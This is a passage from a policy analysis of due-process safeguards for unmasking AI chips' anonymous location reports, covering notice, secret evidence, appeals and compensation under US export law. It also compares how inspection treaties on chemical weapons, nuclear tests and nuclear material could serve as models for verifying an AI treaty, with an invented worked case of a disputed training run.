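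The reviewer could also check the operator's name without contacting the operator. The key holders would send the name to the reviewer alone, who would compare it with copies of the licence files and theft reports. If the operator has a licence for the place the chip reported from, the reviewer could destroy the name and refuse the request. The reviewer would hold sensitive records that need strong protection against theft, but some honest operators would stay unknown to the agency investigating them.

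### How much procedure is worth having

American courts usually use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written reports, and he argued that it owed him a hearing before it did so. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and receive the missed benefits if he won.

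Many foreign operators could not rely on the Mathews v. Eldridge test in court, because they have no rights under the American Constitution, but a legislature can still use it to design a procedure. An operator's interest is mostly commercial, which counts for less than a disabled man's income. However, the Supreme Court refused Eldridge a hearing before his benefits stopped partly because they could be repaid if he later won. Revealing a data centre's location to a rival cannot be reversed, so the same reasoning favours safeguards before unmasking.

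In the million-chip example, about 500 of the 1,260 chips that failed both timing checks (40%) had not been diverted, so the risk of error is high. Suppose a sealed message let the owners of half of those 500 chips clear them before anyone learned who the owners were. If a rightful unmasking does four times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, the message avoids 250 units of harm but loses 4 units of good for every diverted chip that disappears because of the warning. The message therefore does more harm than good once about 63 of the 760 diverted chips (8%) disappear, and smugglers would probably react more often than that.

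So a sealed message is a poor choice when the authority suspects diversion, but it works well for problems such as outdated firmware or a failed rule check, where moving the chip would achieve nothing because the authority already has the signed report.

The advocate does better on all three parts of the test. If he spent four hours on each of the 1,260 requests, the work would take 5,040 hours a year, which is about the workload of three full-time lawyers. He might show, for example by asking whether the two signals shared a cable, that the chance of diversion is well below 60%.

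### Immediate or delayed notice

Once the requester has the operator's name, it can find the operator. The argument for delaying notice is that a warned smuggler can move the chips quickly, destroy invoices or agree a story with his partners. Servers can leave a warehouse by lorry in an afternoon and the country by air the next day.

American law already lets investigators postpone notice for such reasons. For demands for customers' stored messages, Section 2705 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* accepts five reasons for delay: danger to someone's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and any other serious threat to an investigation or undue delay of a trial. It also lets a court forbid the provider to tell anyone. Section 3103a, *Additional grounds for issuing warrant* (U.S. Code, 2020), covers search warrants and uses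 the same list, except that delaying a trial is not enough by itself. The *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2026), which the House of Representatives passed in August 2026, would tighten the rules for these secrecy orders.

| | Delay for stored messages, § 2705(a) | Secrecy order on a provider, § 2705(b) | Search warrant, § 3103a | Secrecy order under the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
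| First period | Up to 90 days | As long as the court thinks appropriate | Up to 30 days, or a later fixed date if the facts justify it | Up to 90 days, or a year in child-exploitation cases |
| Who approves it | A court, or a senior official if the demand is a subpoena | A court | A court | A court, normally with written findings |
| Extensions | Up to 90 days each | No rule | Normally up to 90 days each, on updated facts | Up to 90 days each, with a new decision |

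None of these rules would guarantee notice to a chip's operator. An American agency can already obtain an internet customer's name without telling the customer, and the Constitution may not require notice even of a physical search. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* describes a case in which a man named Simons challenged a search because agents had not given him timely notice, and the court rejected his constitutional claim.

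Open-ended secrecy tends to become routine. According to Congressional Record (2026), Representative Jamie Raskin told the House that the Justice Department's three-year cap on secrecy orders is only a policy, which it can ignore. Scott Fitzgerald, the House bill's sponsor, said Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas covering nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024, nearly all with secrecy orders. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) warned that a journalist who wasn't even a suspect could have her records seized and never find out. Someone in that position can't ask a court to end the secrecy. By Raskin's account, the House had passed the bill twice before, but it had not passed the Senate. A companion measure, the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January.

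For chips, section 3103a is the best starting point because a court controls every extension and must hear current facts. The operator should normally receive notice within a week. The reviewer could allow a delay of up to 30 days if specific facts show that someone is likely to move chips or destroy evidence, and could renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Officials of the requesting agency should never be able to renew it themselves. The delay should end when the reason for it does. If agents receive a name on 1 March and inspect the building on 20 March, they can no longer argue on 21 March that notice would lead someone to clear out the building before they inspect it. The House bill would require investigators to tell the court of such a change within 14 days.

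After a year, only a court should be able to extend the delay in notifying the operator. Investigators will object that smuggling inquiries last longer, as the one into Megaspeed did. But officials interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, and a notice after that would have told the company little it hadn't already guessed.

The House bill would also require a court, before ordering secrecy, to consider whether investigators could safely tell someone within the customer's organisation, or its lawyer. This approach suits companies, and each chip operator could register an outside lawyer to receive the notice. While notice to the operator is delayed, that lawyer could challenge the unmasking under a duty of secrecy, unless there is evidence that the operator set up the arrangement to be tipped off.

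The notice should include the report's hash, the rule the operator may have broken, the date of the opening, everyone who received the name, the reason for any delay and the deadline for an appeal. It should go to the first buyer by letter and to the chip by sealed message, since the buyer may have sold the chip. The reviewer can send the sealed message without knowing the name, so an agency can't avoid the deadline by failing to post the letter. The authority should also publish yearly totals of delays and extensions, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* does for search warrants.

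### Evidence the operator may not see

A notice is of little use if all the evidence behind the request is secret. Courts have dealt with this problem in three ways, and none gives the accused the whole file.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. On the advice of CFIUS, a government committee that reviews foreign investment, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The government had given the company neither the reasons nor the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government owed Ralls notice of the planned decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to respond. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. Under this rule, an operator would have almost nothing to respond to if the case rested almost entirely on a classified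 intercepted message.

The European courts went further in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The EU then sent him a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the court ruled that judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the measure. It found that none of the reasons given against Kadi met that test. If the authority withholds evidence from the court, the judges must decide on the basis of what it has disclosed. Kadi therefore got a usable statement of the allegations and a court that tested them, but the UN had already taken him off its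 list before the 2013 ruling, 11 years after adding him.

British courts use special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers that read the secret evidence and challenge it at a closed hearing. Once an advocate has read the evidence, they normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent. For example, if the file places the client in Hong Kong on 3 June, the advocate can't ask where the client was that day. Since 2009, judges have in some cases required the government to tell the client enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

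A chip scheme could combine the three by giving the operator all the evidence that isn't secret and a summary of the rest, while an advocate and an appeal judge read the originals. The standing advocate would already know the file, but that would also prevent him from speaking freely to the operator, who would need a separate lawyer. That lawyer could still write to the advocate, for example to say that the chip had been at a repair shop all week. If the agency can't summarise its intelligence without exposing the source, the appeal judge should disregard that intelligence and ask whether the remaining evidence would have been enough to unmask the operator, even though this would sometimes mean deleting a real smuggler's name.

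### What American export law leaves out

The version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Huizenga offered in June 2026 gives operators neither notice nor an appeal. It also applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American export controls. That section, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts "functions exercised" under the 2018 law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on public rulemaking, formal hearings and court review. The 1979 export law had a similar exemption from court review, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major export-control statute that did.

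The June text restores one of these protections by requiring Commerce to publish proposed rules and ask for comments. It doesn't restore ordinary court review, in which a judge asks whether an agency had enough evidence and gave sensible reasons. An operator whose chip Commerce had unmasked because of one faulty reading could not get that question before a judge. Some narrower challenges survive:

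- **A claim under the Constitution.** The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to bar such claims, and section 1762 mentions only the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Ralls* the judges heard the company's complaint about procedure although the statute barred review of the president's decision. But a foreign operator with no property or presence in the United States would probably have no constitutional right to assert.
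- **A claim that the agency exceeded its legal powers.** Courts call this *ultra vires* review, and it rarely succeeds.
- **A defence against a penalty.** Section 1762 has two exceptions, which preserve hearings for certain penalties, including those for violating export rules. An operator accused of smuggling could contest the evidence there. An honest operator, whom nobody charges, would have no such hearing.
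- **A request for documents.** Section 1762 leaves the Freedom of Information Act in place, but the June text also applies section 1761(h), which lets Commerce withhold much of what it collects under the export law.
- **An appeal within Commerce.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review* provides for one. It goes to a senior official of the same department, and the 45-day deadline runs from a written notice, which nobody has to send to an unmasked operator.

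*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, shows the limits of the second challenge. Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its Entity List over alleged forced labour, which the mill denied. Since ordinary review was unavailable, the mill had to show that Commerce had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and it failed. The mill also argued that Commerce had ignored its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing, but the judges doubted that breaking a regulation could support such a claim. They did not decide the mill's separate constitutional claim.

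In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, examines what this means for Commerce's broad use of "national security". The decision may not help an unmasked operator much. In the spinning-mill case, Katsas treats an *ultra vires* claim as even harder to win than a claim under the deferential rule that *Loper Bright* abolished, and adds further deference on foreign affairs and security.

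It therefore matters whether the safeguards are in a regulation or a statute. If Commerce sets the standard of proof and the notice deadline by regulation, it may be able to violate them without any court intervening. Congress could instead prohibit Commerce by statute from opening a report without the reviewer's written approval, and require it to notify the operator by a certain date. Even *ultra vires* review can enforce clear prohibitions and duties like these. Exempting unmasking from section 1762 would be better still. Commerce would object that lawsuits could expose its sources and slow urgent cases, but judges can read secret evidence in private, and an appeal after the unmasking need not delay the search for a chip.

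### Grounds for appeal

A person or panel other than the reviewer should hear the appeal, and the requester should not share the name further until the appeal is decided. The table shows a possible scheme.

| What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The requester left out or misstated important facts | Deletion, and exclusion of the name and whatever it led to |
| The evidence fell short of the required standard | The same |
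| The key holders revealed more than the ruling allowed | Deletion and exclusion of the excess |
| A recipient used the name for another purpose | Exclusion from that other case, and discipline for the official |
| Someone had stolen the chip or copied its key | Corrected records and, for a copied key, a new key |
| The request was proper, but the chip was honest | Deletion and compensation |

The case in the last row would probably be the most common. All of the roughly 500 honest chips in the example had failed two tests, and a 60% chance of diversion meets even the strictest standard a drafter is likely to choose. Unmasking them was lawful on the evidence available, so an operator that proved its innocence would still lose an appeal based on legal error. If remedies require a legal error, nearly all the honest operators will get none.

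The statute also needs to provide for excluding evidence obtained in breach of its rules. When American investigators break the rules on customer records without violating the Constitution, federal law doesn't let the court exclude the evidence for that reason. In a chip scheme, exclusion should cover licensing and Entity List decisions as well as trials, because those decisions can harm a company that is never charged. The agency could still use facts it had found independently, as it could after a refused emergency request.

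### Repairing the harm

Everyone on the list of recipients should delete their copies and confirm in writing that they have done so. A promise of confidentiality is not a substitute. In November 2026, Brian Mast published export-licence records that named buyers including Baidu and BYD. He called it the most detailed public disclosure in the export law's history, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

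Compensation is harder to design because much of the loss is difficult to price. Under the U.S. Code, someone who deliberately breaks the rules on customer records must pay at least $1,000. The United States is exempt from that provision, but a separate section allows claims against it for wilful violations, with a minimum of $10,000. Neither would help an operator whose unmasking was lawful. But the government already pays internet companies the reasonable cost of finding records it demands, whether or not anyone did wrong. A chip scheme could pay a small fixed sum for each compliant chip it unmasks, to cover lawyers and staff time, plus any further losses the operator can prove.

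The payment should come from the requesting agency's budget, which would give the agency a reason to be careful. At $20,000 a chip, the 500 honest chips would cost it $10 million a year. An operator might slow its own connection to provoke an unmasking and collect the payment, so the scheme should exclude anyone who caused the anomaly on purpose.

Larger claims are possible. In 2009 the British Treasury cut off Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from London's financial markets. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not let the bank respond first. The bank then claimed more than £1 billion, and the government settled in 2019.

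### Stolen chips and copied keys

An operator whose chip was stolen is both a victim and a suspect. It may have reported the theft to the police and the manufacturer months earlier, so the reviewer should check for a theft report before releasing the name. If it didn't report the theft, it will need to produce delivery records, camera footage or an insurance claim. Notifying the operator early usually helps the investigation in these cases, because the operator can supply the serial numbers of everything else the thief took. Once the theft is established, the register should record it so that the next report from the same chip doesn't lead back to the operator.

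It is harder to prove that someone copied a key, because nothing is missing. The operator's best evidence is a signed reply in its own logs that came back fast enough to show the real chip was at its proper location at about the time of the suspicious report. These logs may be kept for only a few months, which is another reason to limit delay in notifying the operator. An innocent operator that isn't told for a year could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

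The manufacturer should then cancel the old key and inspect the chip, because an attacker who has extracted one key may be able to extract its replacement. It is safer to cancel the key by replacing the group's public key and issuing new certificates to every other chip than by publishing the chip's secret *x* so that everyone can reject its signatures. In the design that lets investigators match a seized chip to its old reports without an opening key, anyone who knows *x* could recognise every report the chip had ever sent. Issuing new certificates to a million chips takes time, but a regular firmware update could deliver them.

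Corrections have to reach everyone who received the name, including licensing officers, who might otherwise refuse the operator's next order over a suspicion that investigators have dropped. The spinning mill in Xinjiang asked Commerce to reconsider its listing and was still listed when the appeals court ruled two years later. An operator that has proved theft or forgery should get a decision within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and a signed statement to show suppliers.

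### Customers who rent the chip

Notice to the operator doesn't reach the customer who was renting the chip. This is often harmless, because a location report usually concerns only the operator. But if the report shows a failed rule check, the customer may have broken the rule, and investigators will ask the cloud provider to identify them. The customer could then be investigated without knowing that any chip had been unmasked.

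Under the American law summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*, an agency that searches a customer's bank records can delay telling the customer for 90 days at a time if a court agrees, but must eventually send them the warrant and the date of the search. The law covers only individuals and very small partnerships, so it would not protect most companies that rent AI chips.

A chip statute could require the authority to notify any customer whose name it obtains through an unmasking, with the same limits on delay that apply to notifying the operator. The provider should be free to tell its customers earlier unless the reviewer forbids it for a fixed period. Cloud companies want that freedom. Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance* welcomes the House bill because it would make courts apply a stricter test before stopping providers from informing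 their customers. The customer should also have its own right to appeal, since a provider may not want to argue with the authority that grants its export licences.

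## Requests between states under a treaty

An operator can get a wrongful unmasking corrected only if there is a judge whom the agency must obey, and there is usually no such judge when one state wants to unmask another state's chip. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and a government with a secret AI project has little reason to consent. The accused state may also be the operator, in which case notifying the operator warns the suspect. The accuser's best evidence may be an intercepted call or a spy's report, which it won't describe to anyone, especially the accused.

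No treaty on AI chips exists, but states have negotiated rules for chemical weapons, nuclear tests and nuclear material that cover who may demand an inspection, on what evidence, and who can stop it. An inspection is more intrusive than opening one report, but both need rules on how much evidence an accuser must present first.

### Chemical weapons: proceed unless blocked

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Director-General checks that it is complete and sends it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

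The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 seats, so 31 members would have to vote against the inspection, and an abstention helps the accuser. The two states in the dispute can't vote.

In effect, the accusing state only has to show that its request isn't absurd. It must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but the article doesn't restrict the type of information, so a defector's story could be enough. The accuser may, but doesn't have to, first ask the accused state for an explanation, which is due within ten days.

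According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, although the treaty took effect in 1997. States have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of mission, in Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation unless a member state asks, as the Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

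The reasons are probably political. A state that accuses a rival and finds nothing helps to clear it, and may face a request in return. The easy evidence rule led to neither many abusive requests nor any inspections.

Disuse also causes practical problems. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states still hadn't told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country. An opening key that nobody had used for 28 years might fail too, for example if some of the people holding parts of it had retired, so key holders should practise regularly on test chips.

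### Nuclear tests: stop unless approved

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so the rule has not been tested in a real dispute.

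The accused state learns of the request within six hours and has 72 hours to explain itself, while the Council considers the case. If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, explains that some negotiators wanted a full technical evaluation before any vote, but others feared that the short-lived traces of an explosion would disappear in the meantime.

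The treaty is also stricter about evidence. A request must rest on data from a worldwide network of sensors, on technical information that states collect with their own satellites and instruments ("national technical means"), or on both, so a spy's report could not be the basis for one. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exclude national technical means because only a few countries have good ones, but the United States insisted on including them. The requesting state must include all the data behind its request, and every member state receives a copy.

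FAS calls the argument over the default the "red-light, green-light" dispute. Red-light supporters wanted inspections to go ahead automatically unless the Council voted to stop them. Green-light supporters wanted to require a vote in favour, and some of them wanted a two-thirds majority. The 30-vote requirement was the compromise.

The default changes once inspectors are in the country. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority votes to stop it. But drilling for radioactive samples requires majority approval. A treaty on AI chips could likewise set a different default for each step.

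Under the treaty, states may voluntarily announce chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so that nobody mistakes a quarry blast for a nuclear test. This measure would be easy to copy. A state could announce a large approved training run, or planned work on a network that will slow its chips' replies.

### Nuclear material: North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards agreements, it can request a "special inspection" without an accusation from another government if the information from the state is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". This test doesn't require evidence of a violation, so it is closer to the later versions of the Chip Security Act, in which a chip's failure to confirm its location is enough.

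The state normally has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the inspection "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it without delay. The Board has 35 members and usually decides by simple majority.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors had begun finding inconsistencies by July. The plutonium and the waste didn't match each other, and neither matched the history North Korea had given for the fuel. The country might therefore have had more plutonium than it had declared, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

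The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures missing from North Korea's declaration. An IAEA account on a United Nations website describes them as typical nuclear waste stores that the authorities had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. Workers had buried one under soil, but the IAEA had images from before the work began. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) explains that these earlier images showed a layout like that of other radioactive waste stores.

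North Korea refused access to the two sites, saying that they were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that, given those doubts, it couldn't ignore what it knew about the sites. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection. According to an official's recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the Board saw pictures of the waste area before and after it was camouflaged and found them convincing. The Board endorsed the request on 25 February.

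On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Board found only that North Korea had denied access and that the agency couldn't rule out diversion, not that the country had built a weapon. The inspectors still didn't get in, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The only other special inspection took place in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's activities.

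The images were credible for two reasons that would also apply to chips. The agency had found the inconsistencies in its own laboratory before it relied on American intelligence, and Board members could judge the pictures for themselves. An intercepted telephone call has neither advantage unless whoever intercepted it is willing to play the recording.

### How the default changes the evidence

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | Nuclear material |
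|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests | Any member state | Any member state | The IAEA |
| Default | Proceed, unless three-quarters of the Council object within 12 hours | Stop, unless 30 of 51 members approve within 96 hours | The state must agree, unless the Board calls the inspection essential and urgent |
| Evidence | Any appropriate information | Sensor data or technical intelligence | The state's information is inadequate |
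| Record | No request by July 2025 | Treaty not in force | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |

Suppose a treaty on AI has a council of 51 states, of which 12 side with the accuser, 12 side with the accused and 27 are undecided. Under the test-ban rule, the accuser needs 30 votes for the request to go ahead, so it has to win over 18 of the undecided states. Under the chemical-weapons rule, the accused needs 39 votes to stop the request, so it has to win over all 27.

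Most of the undecided governments would have no satellites or intercepts of their own. If the request needs their approval, the accuser has to give them evidence they can check, and may have to reveal how it collects intelligence. The accuser can keep nearly everything secret if the request goes ahead automatically, but the accused then has little protection against a fabricated accusation.

For chips, it seems best to let steps that reveal little proceed unless the council blocks them, and to require approval before anyone identifies a site. The council can recall inspectors partway through an inspection, but it can't undo the disclosure of a data centre's location to a rival.

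The choice of default also affects who can use the opening key. If the key is split among all 51 council members so that any 30 can open a report together, the split enforces the test-ban rule, because nobody can decrypt a report without 30 willing governments. The chemical-weapons rule is harder to build into the key. A request would have to succeed whenever at least 13 members didn't object, so 13 parts of the key would have to be enough to open a report. Any 13 governments could then also open reports in secret, without making a request. If the design requires a part held by the accused state, that state has a veto whatever the treaty's voting rule.

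### Managed access and abusive requests

The chemical and nuclear-test treaties let an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation, which is called managed access. Under an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit laboratory tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present, and offer access to a certain number of buildings that the inspectors pick at random. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way.

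Some of these methods would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre, because the inspectors have come to see the computers. The limit on laboratory tests is a better example to follow. A program could examine the records of a training run and report only whether the run exceeded the permitted size, without showing inspectors the AI model or its data. Inspectors could also check 50 racks chosen at random from 1,000. For an anonymous report, managed access could mean revealing only the country that registered the chip.

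The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on the inspectors' draft report and to point out unrelated information that shouldn't circulate. The treaty lets the state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, which would matter for AI because private companies own most large data centres. FAS concludes that a state wouldn't necessarily break the treaty if its constitution delayed the inspectors, but the state would still have to look for another way to show compliance.

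The penalties for abusive inspection requests are mild. After a chemical-weapons inspection, the treaty's Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's Council could go further by charging the state for the preparations, or by suspending its right to request inspections or to serve on the Council.

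Neither treaty punishes an honest mistake. This is sensible, because a state with good but incomplete evidence would otherwise keep quiet. However, a state could make accusations about five of a rival's military data centres in one year and, when inspections found nothing, claim to have made five honest mistakes. A map of those data centres would be worth much more to the accusing state than the inspections cost. A treaty on chips could therefore require stronger evidence from a state after each wrong accusation, and lower the requirement again after a few years.

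A treaty could also avoid arguments over evidence by giving each side a small quota of unmaskings. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year without requiring any suspicion of a violation. A quota would let states request unmaskings without revealing intelligence sources, but each state would probably use it on the sites it was most curious about.

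### Proposals for AI treaties

Recent papers on verifying AI treaties discuss how states could check one another in much more detail than what would justify an accusation. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no state can reliably learn the details of another's computing from outside. Satellites and spies can show the broad outline, such as how much power equipment a country is installing. Intelligence may therefore help an accuser identify the right building, but it is unlikely to prove that a forbidden training run took place there.

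Harack and colleagues put more hope in cooperation. They propose a data centre that both sides have inspected, where they could run tests on secret material without seeing it. They think states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives intelligence a larger role, as one of six largely independent ways to detect violations. The others are security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device outside the chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The paper rates the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and notes that third parties find it hard to verify, which is the difficulty an accuser would have with 27 undecided governments. It also calls for several parties to approve any enforcement action that works through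 the chips themselves.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a chip could prove roughly where it is without revealing its exact location. But their approach starts with an inventory: inspectors locate the chips once and then monitor them. Somebody would therefore hold a list of chips by site, and anonymous reports would protect a state only if its rivals couldn't get that list. Scher and Thiergart share the concern about extracted keys, and they think physical inspections can often replace technical features that don't exist yet.

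None of the three papers' summaries sets a standard of evidence for identifying a chip or inspecting a data centre. Harack and colleagues list political choices that an agreement has to settle, including how certain the verifying state must be.

### A disputed training run

The following case and its figures are invented. A treaty forbids unapproved training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips, it would take about 96 days.

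State A cites an anonymous report from a chip indicating that the chip took part in a run above the limit. The reply time places the chip within 300 kilometres of a landmark server in state B, near the border with a third country. A also says it has intelligence about a secret project in B but refuses to describe that intelligence.

| Step | What A must show | What B can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A genuine report and the rule it seems to break | Whether the chip's check measures training correctly |
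| Fresh reports | A specific point that B's answer leaves open | The server's timing and the chip's software version |
| Country only | A 10% chance of a violation | Whether the key holders decrypted the label correctly |
| Site | A 40% chance | Whether technical tests reflect B's actual work |
| Inspection | A 50% chance and 30 votes | The area, the methods and what the inspectors may see |

B has 72 hours to answer the request for clarification. It replies that its chips were running a weather model and that the check mistook this for AI training. Such mistakes are common, so the treaty organisation's engineers put the chance of a violation at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. They give A's intelligence no weight because A hasn't shown them any of it.

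A can still make its intelligence useful later by writing down which site it suspects, adding a long random number and publishing a hash of the two. Nobody can read the site's name from the hash, and A can't change its prediction afterwards. Without the random number, B could compute the hash for each of its data centres that are large enough, of which there are only about 20, until it found a match.

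One faulty meter can produce one bad report, but a forbidden run needs about 30,000 chips and should produce thousands. The organisation therefore has every chip reporting from the area repeat the check, which doesn't identify anyone. Nearly 30,000 fail. Suppose this result is six times as likely in a forbidden run as in a lawful job that has confused the check. The odds of a forbidden run then rise from 1 to 24 to 6 to 24, a probability of 20%. If only the original chip had failed, the case should have ended, unless A could show that someone had stopped the others from reporting.

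A 20% chance is enough to justify revealing which country registered the chip. The key holders open the country label on the original report and on ten of the other reports, chosen at random in case somebody planted the first chip. All 11 chips are registered in B, so B has to account for them. If they had been registered in the neighbouring country, the organisation would have had to ask that country whether it had lost them. Learning that the chips are registered in B doesn't change the 20% chance, because B's lawful chips carry the same label.

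The site step requires a probability of 40%, so A needs better evidence. The organisation runs a similar weather model in a data centre that both sides have inspected, and finds that the check makes far fewer mistakes than the engineers had assumed. Suppose this multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. B objects that its own model is different but declines the organisation's offer to test it under seal.

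The key holders then reveal the site to the organisation's inspectors, but not to A. A discloses its prediction to the inspectors, which names the same site. A random guess would match only one time in 20, but A could have worked out from satellite images which site was busiest. The engineers therefore multiply the odds by only three, which brings them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A's source remains secret, but the inspectors will have to tell the council about the match, and that will confirm the location to A.

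The council approves an inspection with 33 votes. The inspectors count 40,000 chips, which could have supplied 3.84 million chip-days over 96 days. A forbidden run needs 2.9 million, so B can clear the site by proving that at least a quarter of its capacity, about 950,000 chip-days, went to lawful work during that time. Scher and Thiergart describe this "compute accounting", in which the verifying side re-runs some of the declared work to check the records. B can keep its customers and the contents of its models secret.

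The accounting clears B only if the site worked alone. A developer can spread training over several data centres, so inspectors would also have to check how much data passed between this site and others. B could also destroy the records they need. Under the chemical-weapons rules, a state can keep inspectors away from the suspected building for up to 108 hours after they land, and B could erase its logs in minutes. The treaty should require each large data centre to deposit a hash of its logs every day. B could still delete a log, but it could not rewrite one undetected, and inspectors could treat the missing hours as unexplained.

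The thresholds in this case depend heavily on how dangerous the parties think a forbidden run is. If they judge the benefit of a rightful inspection to be nine times the harm of a wrongful one, the formula for setting thresholds requires only a 10% chance of a forbidden run, and A could have asked for an inspection after the fresh reports. The parties should agree on the level of danger in the treaty, since A would call it extreme once it had a suspect.

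### When a state refuses or delays

State B might not cooperate. It could keep its chips from responding, ask for more time at every step, or turn inspectors away at the airport, as North Korea effectively did. Sceptics could reasonably conclude that careful evidence rules are pointless between states that can ignore them.

Defenders of inspections reply that a refusal is itself evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make refusal a breach in its own right. The North Korean case shows the advantage of the second approach, since the Board could condemn the refusal without proving that any plutonium was hidden.

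A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when honest states would rarely refuse the same request. An honest state loses almost nothing by sending fresh anonymous reports. If 90% of violators but only 5% of honest states would refuse to send them, a refusal is 18 times as likely from a violator, and it would have raised the chance of a violation in B from 4% to 43%. Honest states have more reason to refuse an inspection of a military data centre. If 90% of violators and 60% of honest states would refuse one, a refusal raises the chance of a violation only from 75% to 82%. Good managed access makes a refusal stronger evidence because it leaves honest states with fewer reasons to refuse.

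Iraq shows the danger of relying too heavily on obstruction as evidence. It obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of usable weapons.

Delay is easier to deal with. The council can treat a missed deadline as a refusal, and the test-ban treaty requires its Council to decide within 96 hours of the request, whether or not the accused state has replied. FAS points out that a state that replies slowly risks an inspection that a prompt answer might have prevented.

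Punishing a state for refusing an inspection is hard. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other over AI, can both veto them as permanent members. If either refused an inspection, the other's main response would be to stop complying with the treaty's limit. A government that suspects a violation may therefore prefer to keep negotiating over weak evidence rather than press for an inspection and provoke a refusal that ends the treaty.
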